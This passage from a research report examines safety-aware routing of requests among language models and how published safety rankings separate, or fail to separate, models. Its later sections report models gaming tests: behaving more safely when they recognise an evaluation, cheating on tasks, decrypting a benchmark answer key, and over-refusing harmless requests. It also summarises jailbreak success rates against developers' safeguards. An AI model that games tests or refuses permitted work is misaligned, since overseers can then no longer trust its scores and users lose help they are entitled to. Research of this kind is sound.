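| 5 | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 44 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.082 |

The router does worse than the hindsight choice at every pool size. With 44 models it could not have done better than that choice, because in each hidden group at least one model gave no harmful answers. The router does slightly better than a model that an operator could actually have picked, lowering harm by 0.007 with two models and by 0.031 with 44.

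However, very little of this improvement came from matching requests to models. In 82% to 91% of cases with the smaller pools, the router sent every test request to the model the operator would have picked without it. With 44 models, the best λ in training was 0 in all five rounds, so the router again used one model for everything. In three rounds this was the fixed model. In the other two it was a different model that turned out to be safer, and those two rounds produced the whole gain of 0.031. The gain therefore came from a better way to pick a single model, which an operator could use without routing each request separately.

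The gain also depends on which model grades the answers. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the test with 44 models, using each of HELM Safety's two judges alone. The router had no advantage over the fixed model with the GPT judge and an advantage of 0.010 with the Llama judge.

### Why familiar requests are easier

The router did much better when the test requests resembled the training ones. In another version of the experiment, the researchers split the 393 behaviours at random, so the router had usually seen other examples from the same category. It then beat even the hindsight choice at every pool size, by 0.015 to 0.036, and often used more than one model.

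The difference comes from how well the router could predict harm. The chance that it rated a harmful case as riskier than a harmless one was 0.86 on familiar categories and 0.65 on new ones; guessing would give 0.5. With 44 models, a router that relied entirely on its predictions for each request would have needed about 0.68 to match the model picked in training. Predictions based on a much larger language model reached 0.69 on new categories at little extra cost, but Bhatti and Vaddina did not test whether a router using them would reduce harm.

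The random split is the better test for an operator that sees the same few kinds of misuse repeatedly, and routing each request separately is worthwhile in that case. The hidden categories are the better test for an operator that mainly fears new kinds of misuse. Real traffic probably contains both repeated and new kinds, but the study does not estimate the proportions.

Even a perfect router may reduce harm only slightly. The researchers calculated how much harm a router could prevent in two-model pools if it always chose the model that would give the safer answer. The figure was 0.080 on HELM Safety's 393 harmful behaviours and ranged from 0.002 to 0.062 on six other sets of safety tests. The potential gain was small wherever most models already did well.

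On AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that use tools such as email, a perfect router that chose the model before the agent started work would also have reduced harm only slightly, by at most two percentage points, because one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a harm rate of only 0.002. Adding a defence to a weak model reduced harm more. The strongest defence cut GPT-4o's harm rate from 0.477 to 0.068 on the attacks that the researchers could compare. An operator whose customers insist on a particular model may therefore reduce harm more by protecting that model than by routing.

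All these routers chose a model before seeing any answer, so their results for new categories are not evidence against cascades that check the finished answer for harm.

### Where the traffic would go

If operators used routers like this one for new kinds of harm, the safest model would receive nearly all the traffic, even if the second-safest were only slightly less safe. A developer just behind the leader would have a strong reason to improve its model's safety, but one far behind could make its model much safer without gaining any requests.

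This weakens Quirke and colleagues' hope that routers would reward small companies for doing one thing well. If a developer built a model that was unusually good at handling requests about fraud, for example, a router that had fallen back on average harm would send it those requests only if it was the safest model overall. The developer would have a better chance on familiar requests, where the router did choose between models.

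The top-rated model can also change with the judge and the kinds of harm tested. In HELM Safety's results, the two judges ranked different models as safest and agreed on only three of the top five. In two-model pools, the model that looked safer in training was more harmful on harm categories hidden during training 21% of the time, and its harm rate in those cases was 0.20 higher on average. With a random split, this happened 6% of the time and the average gap was 0.04.

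*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) found similar instability in tests of accuracy. Fourteen recent models answered 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi, covering seven types of task. Five different models came first across seven ways of scoring the answers and a separate ranking for each language. Lee also ran the whole test twice with identical settings, and 5.4% of the results changed between right and wrong. Under the main scoring rule, which required a correct answer both times, the winner led by one question, although its own score had changed by three questions between the two runs.

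A router that sent everything to the winner would therefore have awarded all the traffic based on a difference smaller than the noise. The same could happen with safety scores when the leading models are close. Splitting traffic among models that the operator cannot reliably tell apart would reduce the role of luck in which company gets paid, but it would also weaken the reward for a small but real improvement.

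Lee's results also suggest a way to spread traffic across more models without predicting the best one for every question. A simple table that assigned one model to each combination of task type and language got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best fixed model got 245 right for $7.69. These figures probably overstate how well the table would do on new questions, because Lee built and tested it on the same ones. A safety operator could make a similar table with one model for each category of harm. Developers could then compete to be the safest in a category, but the table would not cover new kinds of harm.

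Sending everything to the safest model can also make a service less useful. The model with the lowest harm rate in HELM Safety's results was overcautious, ranking 37th out of 44 on over-refusal. A router that measured only harm would still send it every prompt. Bhatti and Vaddina's main experiment could not detect this loss of usefulness because all its test prompts asked for something harmful.

### Scoring safety separately from usefulness

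The case for routing is stronger when traffic is mixed, because the safest model may not be the most useful one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with SCRouter, described earlier, which estimates how security-sensitive each request is and weights safety accordingly.

The researchers' benchmark, SCRouterBench, contains 38,869 requests. About half test usefulness, in areas such as mathematics and expert knowledge, and half test what they call security. Twelve open-weight models answered every request under 12 different limits on answer length, so the router had 144 combinations of model and limit to choose from for each request. The researchers used 70% of the requests for training, 10% for adjusting the router and 20% for testing. They also collected 2,753 requests from sources not used to train or adjust the router.

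"Security" here covers privacy, stereotypes and moral judgement as well as avoiding harmful output. The security score could therefore improve even if a model helps people cause harm about as often as before.

The researchers measured how much of the gap between random choice and a perfect router each router closed. For example, if random choice got 50% of requests right and a perfect router got 90%, a router that got 70% right would have closed half the gap. The reported figures average this over a range of costs. Zhang and colleagues compared SCRouter with several others, including R2-Router, which also chooses both a model and a length limit, and RADAR, which rates models on a single scale of ability:

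| Share of the gap closed | SCRouter | R2-Router | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources, all requests | 60.9% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Familiar sources, usefulness | 52.9% | 49.4% | 44.9% |
| Familiar sources, security | 72.0% | 39.1% | 27.4% |
| New sources, all requests | 48.1% | 15.6% | 27.7% |
| New sources, usefulness | 49.6% | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| New sources, security | 47.3% | 0.3% | 19.9% |

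On familiar sources, SCRouter was only slightly better than R2-Router at finding useful answers but much better at finding secure ones. Scoring usefulness and security separately made the biggest difference. Merging them into a single prediction reduced the share of the gap closed from 60.9% to 49.9%. Keeping the predictions separate but giving every request the same safety weight reduced it only to 54.0%.

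To get this result, a router had to account for which quality mattered for each request, as well as have more options. R2-Router had the same 144 options as SCRouter, but on security it did barely better than a router limited to the 12 models.

This is better news for developers of safe models than Bhatti and Vaddina's results. When the router can recognise a risky request, it can send it to a model that would rarely be chosen for usefulness. In every category, a perfect router would also have spread requests about as widely as an even split among 6 to 11 of the 12 models. This only shows how many models could have earned some traffic, because SCRouter fell well short of perfect.

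The headline figures compare SCRouter with random choice, so they do not show how much better it is than the best fixed model. Random choice can be very easy to beat. On HELM Safety's harmful behaviours, picking one of the 44 models at random gave a harm rate of 0.336, while the best fixed model, picked with hindsight, had a rate of 0.033. A perfect router would have had a rate of zero, so always using the best fixed model would have closed 90% of the gap between random choice and perfect routing. Zhang and colleagues report that the best fixed combination of model and length limit performed well below a perfect router in every category of SCRouterBench, so routing could still help there. But an operator would also want to know how much of that possible improvement SCRouter achieves.

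The models were fairly small, with 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and every test was a single text exchange. Larger commercial models may differ less in safety, in which case routing between them would improve safety less. The researchers describe SCRouter as "a cost-aware routing layer, not a safety guarantee."

The router's main weakness was recognising unfamiliar risks. Its classifier correctly identified 99.6% of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% of those from new sources, so it treated about a quarter of the latter as ordinary requests. The wording of a prompt can also steer routers towards a particular model.

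The classifier also mistook 13.3% of ordinary requests from new sources for risky ones. These false alarms matter more in practice than in the benchmark, where about half the requests were security tests. Suppose that 30 out of every 1,000 real requests are risky and that the error rates are the same. The classifier would flag about 22 of the risky requests and 129 of the ordinary ones. If the router sent every flagged request to the safest model, 85% of that model's traffic would be ordinary requests, so its developer would have good reason to make it useful as well as safe.

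## Published safety rankings and how well they separate models

A router operator that does not want to test every model can take safety scores from a published ranking. Cloud companies, universities, security firms and nonprofits all produce these rankings. The gaps between models' scores matter most to providers, because when two models score almost the same, a small difference in price or quality can outweigh the difference in safety.

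### Microsoft's leaderboard and its router

Microsoft publishes a safety ranking and also runs a router, so it could easily connect the two. The ranking is part of Foundry, a service businesses use to access models from Microsoft and many other developers. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, announced the ranking as a preview in June 2025, and Microsoft still labels it a preview in its documentation.

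The leaderboard uses HarmBench, a public set of prompts that ask for harmful material, such as help with cybercrime or weapons. Microsoft sends the prompts without the techniques attackers use to get past refusals, and switches off Foundry's own content filters. The attack success rate therefore measures how often a model complies with plain harmful requests, not how well it would withstand a determined attacker or how much harmful output would get through with the filters on.

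A chart plots each model's quality against its safety. Liu suggests using it to find the safest model at a given level of quality, or the highest-quality model that meets a chosen safety threshold. But quality and safety scores can conflict. Microsoft's quality index includes a chemistry test, while another of its safety rankings penalizes models for knowledge of hazardous chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. A developer that improves its model's knowledge of chemistry might therefore raise the model's quality ranking but lower its ranking for safety.

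Microsoft warns that no single public test can cover every aspect of safety, and that many tests are saturated, with most models scoring too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Some tests also correspond poorly to the risks they are meant to measure. Only some models in the catalogue have scores. A router that used the scores would need a rule for the rest, and whether it excluded them or assumed an average score could determine whether a new developer got any traffic.

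Microsoft's router does not appear to use the safety scores, so a developer that halved its attack success rate would gain no traffic from it. Microsoft describes the router as optimising quality, cost and latency, with three modes called Balanced, Cost and Quality. In the default Balanced mode, Microsoft's *Model router* considers models within a small quality range of the best one for the prompt, for example 1% to 2%, and picks the cheapest. Microsoft's *Model router* catalogue page lists the same three modes for a recent version that added Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6.1 models.

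Safety can still affect the traffic before routing starts. Customers can restrict the router to a subset of models, and Microsoft advises them to get their security team's approval for each model and use the subset as a "compliance gate". If a security team consults the leaderboard, as it might, the score would work like a safety threshold. Customers also set one content filter for everything that passes through the router. The filter narrows the gap between models in how much harm reaches users, so customers have less reason to pay extra for a safer one.

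### Averages that hide the differences

HELM Safety, the Stanford benchmark used in Bhatti and Vaddina's experiments, averages scores from several tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues introduced it in *HELM Safety* (2024), with five tests and 24 models, because each developer was reporting a different, narrow selection of safety results.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, retrieved all the scores below on 3 November 2025. Newer models have since replaced most of these models, but the scores still show what averaging does. The last column comes from HELM AIR, a second Stanford benchmark. Higher scores are better in every column.

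| Model | HarmBench | Lowest score on the other four tests | HELM Safety average | HELM AIR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

HarmBench scores vary widely between the models, but every model scores at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests. Stanford AIMS's catalogue of AI tests now marks three of those four as saturated, in its entries *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest*. Its data come from a later release of HELM Safety that covers 81 models.

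GPT-5 leads Grok-4 by 0.58 on HarmBench but by only 0.14 on the average, and HarmBench accounts for about 0.12 of that 0.14. Suppose a router treats a score's shortfall from 1 as the harm rate and gives it a weight of 0.30, as in the earlier example. Grok-4 would then need a quality lead over GPT-5 of about 4 percentage points to offset the gap in average scores, or about 17 to offset the gap on HarmBench. A harm ceiling of 0.10 would admit four of the six models based on the average, but only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on HarmBench.

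Averaging also weakens the incentive to improve. If xAI raised Grok's HarmBench score from 0.40 to 0.65, the average would rise by only 0.05.

HELM AIR, which covers security, content, societal and legal risks, ranks the six models in the same order as the HELM Safety average but spreads them over 0.53 points instead of 0.14. A router that picked the safest model would make the same choice with either benchmark, but the wider spread could change the choice of a router that weighed safety against quality and cost.

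Letter grades can hide differences in score. In the index published in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, the models ranked 2nd to 16th all receive a B, with scores from 65 to 79. A router that used only the grades would treat these 15 models as equally safe.

### Single requests and longer conversations

Microsoft's leaderboard tests each model with single requests, but an attacker who meets a refusal can keep trying. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report by the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models both ways. Each model received 2,006 single requests and, on average, about 466 attacks spread over longer conversations. These are some of the attack success rates, where lower is better:

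| Model | Single requests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off look equally safe on single requests, but in conversations about 8% of attacks succeeded against Nova 2 Lite and 88% against Grok. If a router capped the attack success rate at 10%, it would exclude Nova 2 Lite based on the single-request scores. Based on the conversation scores, Nova 2 Lite would be the only one of the 15 models to qualify.

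The extra turns may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also covered different prompts and kinds of harm. The conversation test also cannot reliably separate six of the models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored between 11.2% and 13.5%. Each score is based on about 466 attacks, so its margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points, and probably more because attacks within the same conversation are related. A router that always picked the lowest score would choose among these six largely by luck.

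Switching on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, halved Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that limiting answer length had a similar effect. A safety score therefore applies to a model at particular settings, and an operator using different settings cannot rely on it.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers think models are unsafe without extra protection. Its researchers chose many of the prompts because they were likely to succeed, and Conley and Chang caution that the rates do not estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Both points cast more doubt on how high the rates are than on the finding that the order changes.

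### Comparing developers' safeguards

Developers add further safeguards to many of their models, such as filters that check requests and answers. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the security of four developers' flagship models with these safeguards in place in July 2026.

The researchers assembled 1,500 attack methods from publicly known techniques, 1,000 of them chosen at random and 500 put together by an experienced tester. They tried each method on a small sample of harmful requests, then tested the more successful ones on more, eventually using 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A method counted as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

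| Model | Universal methods among 1,000 chosen at random | Universal methods among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

This test separates weaker safeguards from stronger ones far more sharply than an average does, but it cannot rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol because neither failed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, presents the test as a minimum standard that governments could require when buying AI. A router could also use it as a threshold, which would reward Google and xAI for catching up but would not reward Anthropic and OpenAI for improving further.

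In a sample that people also graded, the automated judge missed about 24% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones as successful. These errors probably did not create the gap. The miss rate was similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and an earlier Grok, and human graders who checked 100 answers from each of two earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful attacks that the judge had missed. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were technically correct, so some may have been of little use to an attacker.

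A safety score that includes safeguards applies only to the service tested, because another host may run the same model with different filters or none. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a new safety index on 1 December, handles this by testing closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety filters. This is realistic for an attacker, who can download an open-weight model and run it unfiltered. But for a buyer whose host adds good filters, the scores understate the safety of open-weight models.

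The index combines five tests and covers 56 models. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. One test is based on FORTRESS, in which Scale Labs pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one.

Artificial Analysis leaves bias, manipulation and data privacy out of its index for now, and concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns and that its industry partners identified as the most concerning. If a router used the index, developers would gain no traffic from reducing the omitted harms. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both develop models. This is the kind of opening for influence that Esposito and Zhang warn about in their model, though it does not mean that either company influenced the scores in its own favour.

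The newest models can have similar scores even on difficult tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, uses private test questions and reports the chance that a single attack will succeed. For requests about chemical weapons, the figures published in November 2026 were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. With a safety weight of 0.30, the 4.3-point gap between Astra and Neon would offset a quality difference of only 1.3 percentage points.

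The gap between the models changes if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would break through GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 13% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 44% of the time. With 200 attempts, those figures would rise to 94% and almost 100%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows that a ranking's spread depends partly on how many attempts the scorer assumes an attacker will make.

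### Whether safety scores mostly measure capability

A safety ranking can separate models well while measuring something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues argued that many safety benchmarks largely track a model's general ability. According to Conley and Chang's summary, the paper found that scores for truthfulness, matching human preferences and resisting a fixed set of attacks rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. Scores for bias and for resisting attacks that adapt to the model were much less closely related to ability.

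A strong link would change what a safety weight does. Suppose that a model's harm rate falls in step with its quality, so that h = a − bq, where a and b are the same for every model. Substituting this into the earlier rule, U = q − λc − wh, gives:

U = (1 + wb)q − λc − wa

The last term is the same for every model, so it cannot affect the router's choice. The safety weight only makes quality count for more relative to cost. With b = 0.5 and w = 0.30, quality would count for 15% more. The router would send more requests to capable, expensive models, and developers could earn the safety reward by making their models more capable, which they were already trying to do.

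More recent results do not fit this relationship, at least among leading models. F5 Labs (2026), part of another company that sells security products, reported in July that the average performance of the latest flagship models clustered between about 38% and 53%. On its security score, where higher is better, the same models ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In Cisco's test, 24.7% of attacks in conversations succeeded against GPT-5.4, about twice the rate for its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. The four models in FAR.AI's comparison were all flagships, but their safeguards differed greatly.

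These results are compatible with Ren and colleagues' findings. Ability may explain much of the variation in safety scores between the weakest and strongest models, but other differences will stand out among models of similar ability. Some of the newer tests also use combined techniques or whole conversations, so they may measure something closer to the adaptive resistance that Ren and colleagues found to be less tied to ability. Microsoft's leaderboard still uses a fixed set of prompts, which makes it more vulnerable to their criticism. Differences in safety scores would reflect ability more often when a router chooses between a small, cheap model and a large one than when it chooses among flagships.

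F5's scores can also change sharply from one month to the next. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 70.28, compared with 16.25 in the July report. An operator that copied the scores each month would have treated the same model very differently, and xAI could have gained or lost traffic without changing anything.

### Whether developers respond to the rankings

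Rankings could also influence developers through publicity, even if no router used them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies instead of individual models and recommends improvements to each, such as removing the OpenAI leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation and misalignment to its safety framework, but this does not show that the index prompted the change.

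FAR.AI sent its full report to the leading developers before publication, partly to help them improve their security. xAI had already made some progress on biological requests. Timm and colleagues found 10 universal methods for these requests among the expert's attacks on Grok 4.3, and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. Both models came out before the leaderboard, so the leaderboard cannot have caused either result.

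Microsoft, Cisco and FAR.AI report no case of a developer changing a model or its safeguards because of its place in their rankings. In the nearest documented case, FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade simulated users on harmful topics such as radicalisation, and shared the results privately with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, newer versions of the three companies' models tried this far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The developers may have acted on the results, or they may already have been planning the same improvements.

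FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, which could provide better evidence of how providers respond to it. If Google and xAI improved sharply on the published attacks but not on similar ones that FAR.AI had kept private, they would probably have been responding to the test. Improvement on both would be better for users but harder to attribute to the ranking.

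## How a provider can raise its score without a safer model

The economic illustration used one price for all score-only work, but some ways of raising a safety score are much cheaper or harder to catch than others. Some amount to cheating, while others happen by accident through ordinary decisions, such as training on public data or running a model more cheaply. The provider gets the same extra traffic in either case.

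### Training on the test

Many safety tests use public prompts, so a developer can train its model to refuse those prompts and close variations on them. The model may learn to recognise the wording rather than the harm, and still answer the same request when someone phrases it differently.

Much of the evidence from safety tests concerns filters that screen requests, not models that answer them. In *GuardNet* (2026), a filter called protectai-v2 got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, then caught none of the harmful prompts in a set it had not seen. This may be partly because it was designed to spot hidden instructions, while the new prompts asked for harmful things openly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate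 overall but scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. The new prompts hid their intent better than the public ones, so they would have been harder even for a filter that had memorised nothing.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) used the same judge to score models on a 2024 set of harmful prompts and an updated set. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the new English prompts, and no other model improved. This pattern could mean that developers had trained on the old prompts, or that the new ones were harder.

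Developers can train on test prompts without meaning to. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse more considerately, found 37 of the 440 prompts from the safety test SORRY-Bench in its own training data. Both had drawn on public collections, and the paper excluded the shared prompts from scoring. An overlap of this size would not have changed the score much. If a model gave harmful answers to 10% of the 440 prompts, and to about the same share of the 37, learning to refuse all 37 would lower its rate only to about 9.2%. A developer that deliberately trained on variations of all 440 might get close to zero.

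Private prompts make this kind of gaming harder, as assumed in the economic illustration. But writing new ones costs money each time, outsiders cannot check them, and scores from different years are no longer comparable unless the scorer also reruns the old test, as *AIR-BENCH Live* did. Private prompts also become less effective with use, because testing a model through its developer's service gives the developer a copy.

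A model may also find the answers to a test of ability. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic described cases where its model recognised a web research test and decrypted the answer key. It also noted that answers leak onto the web through academic papers and blog posts. This matters less for a test of refusals, which has no answer key to find.

### Refusing more of everything

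Refusing every request is an easy way to get a low attack success rate, and some real defences come close to doing this. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared ways of making existing models safer. One cut the attack success rate to 5.46%, but the model then refused an average of 75.96% of harmless requests across three over-refusal tests.

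Studies disagree about whether safer models also refuse more harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a strong rank correlation (0.836) between models' safety scores and their over-refusal. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, had safety scores of 98% to 99% but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance among 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

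The two studies used different models and prompts, so both may be right. Neither directly shows what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious. Models differ in both caution and skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of caution. A skilful developer can reduce both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The defence with the 75.96% over-refusal rate is better evidence of what a developer can do without that skill.

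Over-refusal is a proven way to improve a safety score, but it need not be deliberate. A developer that sincerely wants a safe model may train it on thousands of refusals and end up with one that refuses harmless questions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* quotes Llama-3-8B refusing to build a website because it would feature debatable content.

When a scorer also counts over-refusal, the weights determine whether more caution raises the score. Suppose an index counts refusing harmful requests twice as heavily as answering harmless ones. A developer makes its model more cautious, which cuts attack success from 10% to 5% but raises over-refusal from 5% to 15%. The index stays at 0.917. It would have risen if the same 5-point cut in attack success had added fewer than 10 points of over-refusal.

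Over-refusal is also hard to measure. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes an answer that the OR-Bench test counted as a refusal but the researchers considered helpful. It declined part of a request about ordering chemicals but offered safe alternatives. Tests can also disagree. Scores on XSTest had a weak negative correlation with *SSP-Bench*'s own measure of over-refusal, so a developer could look overcautious on one test and not on the other.

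### Publishing the best of many tries

A developer usually has several versions of a model before release. If it tests them all and publishes only the best score, part of that score will be luck, as with the "false floors" in the router experiments.

Suppose ten versions are equally safe, each with a true attack success rate of 10%. The developer tests each on a separate random set of 200 prompts. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the truth by chance, is

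√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of ten such results will be about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate on average, so the developer can expect to report roughly 7%. With 27 versions it could expect about 6%. If all the versions faced the same prompts, their results would vary less and the developer would gain less from choosing among them.

With a safety weight of 0.30, a fall in the safety score from 10% to 7% offsets a quality gap of about 1 percentage point. A safety threshold can magnify the effect. If a router admits models that score 8% or lower, a single version has about a 21% chance of qualifying by luck, but the chance that at least one of the ten versions qualifies is about 90%.

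The best-documented case involves a measure of general quality, not safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million comparisons on Chatbot Arena, the voting leaderboard now called Arena. It found that developers could test several anonymous versions at once and did not have to publish every score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had 10 active between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

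Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to test how much luck affected the scores, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though part of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

Arena disputed several of the conclusions. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. It also said that any developer could test multiple versions if capacity allowed, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced gains of 50 to 100 points from testing many versions, but Arena said the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear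 as new votes came in.

Arena's argument about new votes is persuasive for its own leaderboard but does not apply to most safety tests. People keep voting after a model is released, so a lucky early score tends to correct itself. A safety test with fixed prompts is usually run only once, so the lucky 7% stays in the table until somebody reruns the test.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena still allows several private versions and shares their results only with the developer. But if a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes.

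A safety scorer could do the same by retesting the chosen version on new prompts. In the example, this would require 200 more prompts after the first 2,000, and the expected result would return to 10%. Limiting submissions would work less well for a public test, because the developer can run the test privately as often as it likes. Retesting also avoids the need to judge motives. A conscientious developer will often release whichever version did best on safety, and that version's published score will be too low if it comes from the test used to choose it.

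Private testing can also help a developer train for the leaderboard, because submitting more versions lets it collect more of the leaderboard's prompts. When Singh and colleagues submitted three versions instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mix. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as judge, so the result may not apply to its leaderboard.

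### Behaving differently under test

A model may behave more safely when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". It could inflate a model's safety score even if the developer does nothing to the test.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave models harmful requests wrapped in a role-play designed to get past refusals. They then repeated the test with instructions that described it as a formal safety evaluation and explained how answers would be scored. DeepSeek-V3's share of safe answers rose from 55% to 100%, and Mistral Large's rose from 3% to 78%. A small Qwen model stayed at 5%. Real tests do not include such instructions, so the effect on published scores should be smaller. Even without any hint, the reasoning model QwQ-32B considered in 12% of cases that it might be being tested.

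Other results suggest that knowing about the test is not the main cause. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models several versions of 200 HarmBench prompts. Average compliance was 18.0% for the plain prompts. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only for the test, the second message should have made them comply more often.

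Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models acting as agents responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured substantially improved their results, while giving them a false purpose worsened their results. This may explain the large effects Fan and colleagues found, since their instructions also told the models what counted as a good answer.

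The newest models may be more sensitive to the mention of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it used a single task.

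Anthropic has measured how often this kind of awareness occurs, but less is known about how it affects safety scores. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

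This can happen without any developer intending it. Fan and colleagues suggest that models may learn it from training data that shows people adapting to exams and job interviews. Another possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers during training and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well. The model may learn to aim for high scores instead of doing what its developer wants. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell which of these the model has learned by watching it.

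Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its developer. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about what its grader rewarded and what its developer preferred. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in the second copy's documents the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise. If the models were following their developer, the first copy should have kept the promise more often.

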